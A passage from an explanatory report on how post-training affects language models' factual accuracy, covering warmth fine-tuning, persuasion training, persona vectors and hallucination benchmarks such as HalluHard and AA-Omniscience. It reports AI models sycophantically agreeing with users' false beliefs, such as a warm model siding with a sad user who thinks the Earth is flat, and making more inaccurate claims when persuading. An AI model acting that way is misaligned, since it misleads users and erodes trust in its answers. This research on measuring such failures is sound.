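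The researchers took 1,617 public conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' answers in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validation, while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models that had already been trained as assistants, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. After two passes through the data, the models' answers were much warmer, and further passes added little.

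The warm models made more errors on all four tests. Across the five models, the error rate rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 4.9 on TriviaQA, and 5.4 on Disinfo, which tests whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. Disinfo has only 125 questions, so its increase amounts to about seven more failures per model, but it was one of the largest in relative terms because the original models seldom failed.

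Warmth training probably undoes only part of preference training's improvement on questions about common misconceptions. RLHF raised GPT-3's share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA by 20 to 48 points over SFT, depending on which of OpenAI's figures is used. Comparing the effects of warmth training and RLHF is rough because the models and grading differ.

Errors rose further when users revealed something about themselves. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals, depending on what the researchers added to the question. The figures come from separate regressions, so small differences between rows mean little.

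| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| An emotion | 8.9 points |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. In another example, from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models reject the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warm one may call coughing "an interesting response". According to the summary, warm models also cast doubt on the Apollo Moon landings and the fate of Hitler.

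The abstracts of both versions report increases of 10 to 30 points, more than the average for plain questions. These figures are presumably for particular models under the harder conditions.

Any further fine-tuning might have caused these errors, for instance if the chatbots' answers contained facts the models had never learned. To check this, Ibrahim and colleagues also rewrote the same answers in a cold style, concise and emotionally neutral, and fine-tuned three of the models on them. Across models and conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This is good evidence that the style of the answers caused the errors, rather than the facts in them or fine-tuning itself.

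The warm models also did about as well as before on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, so they had probably retained most of their factual knowledge. The researchers explain the increase in errors by suggesting that warm language in human writing tends to occur alongside a reluctance to contradict people, so a model that learns one picks up the other. This fits the results on false beliefs well but fits TriviaQA less well, because errors rose there even though a plain trivia question contains no belief to contradict.

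The experiment's definition of warmth included validating language, so the training may have taught the models fairly directly to agree with users. A model trained to be kind without validating what users say might lose less accuracy. A developer could also reward accuracy during the same training, which this experiment didn't do. But the effect doesn't depend entirely on fine-tuning. Errors also rose when the researchers only instructted two of the models to be warm, though the increase was smaller and less consistent.

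In these tests the user states the false belief in the opening message, so the tests measure whether a model will correct a user, but not whether it will keep to a correct answer when the user disputes it. A model might do better or worse at the latter because its own correct answer is already part of the conversation.

### Training a model to persuade

Persuasion is another goal that can compete with accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted seven turns on average. A model with web search rated 81% of 466,769 claims from these conversations as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

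The researchers tried two ways of making Llama models more persuasive. The first was SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. For the second, they trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change the user's opinion, had the language model write at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Like RLHF with the same reward, the second method selects for persuasion, but it leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

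The table compares these methods with a change OpenAI made between two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers tested both releases, which they believe are the same size and differ only in post-training.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on persuasive conversations, Llama | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
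| Choosing replies by reward model, Llama | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Imitating persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate, possibly because stronger models had taken part in some of those conversations. Their accuracy dropped slightly, and only when replies were selected using a reward for changing minds. Accuracy fell much more between the two releases of GPT-4o. This is a rare case in which outsiders could see a loss of accuracy coincide with a developer's later post-training. However, OpenAI's methods are secret, and the loss might not appear when the model hasn't been told to persuade. In one experiment, the share of claims that were inaccurate was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released more than two years later.

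The most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from roughly two to ten. To support its argument with that many claims, the model presumably has to include some in which it has lower confidence.

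The false claims themselves don't seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points but persuasion did not increase. Across all conditions, more inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. This is encouraging because a developer could in principle penalise false claims without making the model less convincing. Preference training on biographies showed a similar pattern, in which judges favoured detail and errors came with the detail.

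### Reading the change inside the model

A company that fine-tunes a model for tone may never test whether the tuning made it less accurate. *Persona vectors*, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2025, offer a way to look for such side effects in the model's internal state. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), character traits correspond roughly to directions in the residual stream, the long list of numbers that a model's layers pass along as it processes text. Software can take a plain-language description of a trait, generate responses with and without the trait, and find the direction $v$ that separates them. Sycophancy and hallucination are among the traits with such a direction.

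Adding a multiple of this direction to the internal state $h$ strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Without any retraining, a positive $\alpha$ along the hallucination direction $v$ leads a model to make up more answers, and a negative $\alpha$ leads it to make up fewer. One can also measure how far the model's state lies along $v$ without changing the model. If fine-tuning on friendly conversations moves a model towards hallucination, this measurement could reveal the change before users notice it.

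Such a warning would be useful because the training data may look harmless. The warm rewrites weren't meant to be less accurate than the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on narrow material, such as bad advice or insecure code, caused much broader misbehaviour. However, while moving a model away from hallucination might lead it to say "I don't know" when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, it can't supply the date.

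### Follow-up questions and citations

Most of the tests described so far end after one answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests conversations of three turns. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. The model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims, except in programming, where citations are less natural.

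An automated judge then takes five claims from each answer, searches the web and reads the cited source, including the full text of PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. The paper's example is a claim that SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper exists, but SimpleQA was meant to contain questions whose answers don't change. For programming, the judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist, and marks the whole answer as a hallucination if it finds one.

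The table shows results for two of the strongest models of late 2025, both of which have since had successors.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking, without → with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
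| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

A true claim counts as a hallucination if the model attributes it to the wrong paper, so Claude Opus 4.5's 60% rate may overstate how much of what it stated was false. Without web search, the model has to remember both the fact and where it was published. The rates also depend heavily on the subject. Fan and colleagues note that on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, OpenAI's GPT-5 models hallucinate only about 1% of the time even without web search.

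The judge makes some mistakes. On a sample of about 120 claims, its verdicts on whether the source supported the claim matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Errors on that scale could shift the rates by several points but couldn't account for a difference of 30 points. The sample came only from the research questions, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine is less certain.

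In the three fields that require citations, hallucinations became more common in later turns. The researchers attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, which remain in the conversation history. Only 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later, which only partly supports that explanation. Follow-up questions may also be harder because they tend to ask for more detail. In programming, hallucinations became less common in later turns. Those conversations usually started with a broad request and narrowed to a particular function or bug, which gave models fewer opportunities to make things up.

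The simulated user in HalluHard asks natural follow-up questions without trying to argue. The benchmark therefore shows how errors accumulate in a cooperative conversation, but it provides little evidence about whether models give up correct answers under pressure.

Reasoning before answering helped some models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% without reasoning and 28.8% with a little. The rate rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its direct-answering one. Models that reasoned more also tended to write longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

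The researchers also wrote 350 short questions to test when models abstain. Some were about real but little-known artworks and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others about artworks and papers that don't exist. Models were more likely to decline the questions about invented items and to give false answers about the obscure real ones. A plausible reason is that the training text contains a few mentions of an obscure painting, enough to prompt a guess, but none of an invented one. Tests that use only invented names may therefore overestimate how often models abstain when they lack the information to answer.

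The models also declined far more often on these short questions than they did when writing long answers. A model trained with rewards for admitting ignorance may therefore learn to decline a one-line question about an obscure painter but still make up details about her in a long essay.

### What web search fixes

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but nearly all of the improvement came from research and medical questions. In law the rate fell by about 12 points, and in programming it rose by 3. With web search, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate fell in programming and rose by 2 points in law. The two small increases could easily be due to chance.

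Search mainly stops models from inventing sources. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Even with search, 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's cited a real source that didn't support them.

Some of these remaining errors come from the search tools. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so they may have filled in details from a title and a summary. In other cases, a model has the right text and misreports it. A better tool would eliminate only the first kind of error, and the published rates do not separate the two. Claude's lead over GPT-5.2-thinking may also partly reflect the sources each model cited. Claude cited encyclopaedic sources much more often, while GPT-5.2-thinking more often cited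 research papers, which are harder to report accurately.

For short questions, search works much better. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search, which is close to the maximum possible because about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are wrong. Search also narrows the gap between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports the following scores on Google's FACTS benchmark.

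| Model | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The models are 46 points apart when they answer from memory and only 11 points apart when they can search. The two columns come from separate parts of the benchmark, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the exact benefit of search. Claude's low score from memory may also be partly because it declines to answer more often, which a simple accuracy score counts as an error.

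A test that allows search therefore shows little about how post-training changed a model's use of its own knowledge. Measuring that change requires a test without search.

### The newest models on obscure facts

AA-Omniscience is such a test, and Artificial Analysis keeps running it on new models. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The main result is a net score,

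$$100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

where $c$ is the number of right answers, $i$ wrong ones, $p$ partly right ones and $a$ abstentions. Apart from the partly right answers, this is the same scoring as TruthRL's reward, with the same 50% threshold for answering. Declining every question would earn a score of 0. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues noted that this would have placed fourth among the 36 models they had tested.

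Scores have risen quickly since then. On the original questions, the highest accuracy was 39% in November 2025. Artificial Analysis put it at 57% in April 2026, for GPT-5.5, and the top accuracy on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard reached 67% in September, for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score that month, 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

In October 2026 the firm replaced the test with Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so results from the two versions aren't comparable. The table shows both. The hallucination rate is again a percentage of the questions a model did not get right. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the others and could be off by a few points because of rounding.

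| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | ≈ 49% | 81% | ≈ −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | ≈ 31% | ≈ 49% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 61% | ≈ 24% | ≈ 62% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | ≈ 24% | ≈ 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | ≈ 22% | ≈ 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | ≈ 59% | ≈ 5% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives less than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5 did, but mostly because it gets more questions right. When it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer about 70% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right but has a higher net score, because when it doesn't answer correctly, it usually declines or gives a partial answer. Out of 100 questions, it gets about nine fewer right than Claude Fable 5.1 and about 17 fewer wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 would be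 the better choice only for someone who values a right answer almost twice as much as they mind a wrong one.

A year earlier, at the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to its low hallucination rates, and the high positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1's advantage is now its accuracy, and its hallucination rate is well above that of Claude 4.1 Opus. A developer's models can evidently become less cautious from one generation to the next.

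A low hallucination rate can also come with little knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new version, at 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the old version, at 1%. A model that small can't answer many of these questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all of them.

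The rise in accuracy may be somewhat exaggerated, because Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on leading models and used the results to keep the benchmark difficult. As with TruthfulQA, this kind of selection makes it easier for later models to improve. Memorised answers seem a smaller problem, since the average net score across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions.

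The benchmark may also affect how developers train. Kalai and colleagues wanted popular benchmarks to stop rewarding guesses, and Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of overall ability. According to Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on the test contributes 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate another 5%. In the earlier example, two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One declines the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets eight of them right. The first scores 6 points for accuracy and all 5 for not hallucinating, a total of 11, while the second scores 6.8 and 0, so this part of the index now favors declining over guessing.

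None of these rankings isolates the effect of post-training, since the models also differ in pre-training and probably in size. The test settings differ too. Artificial Analysis lists several scores for the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, and it tested Claude Fable 5.1 with a "fallback", which suggests that another model answered some of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's tendency to decline questions seems to come from post-training, since a base model has no particular tendency to decline, but the scores don't show which training stage produced it or how many right answers were lost as a result. Readers could tell only if Google published results for the model's earlier checkpoints, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023.
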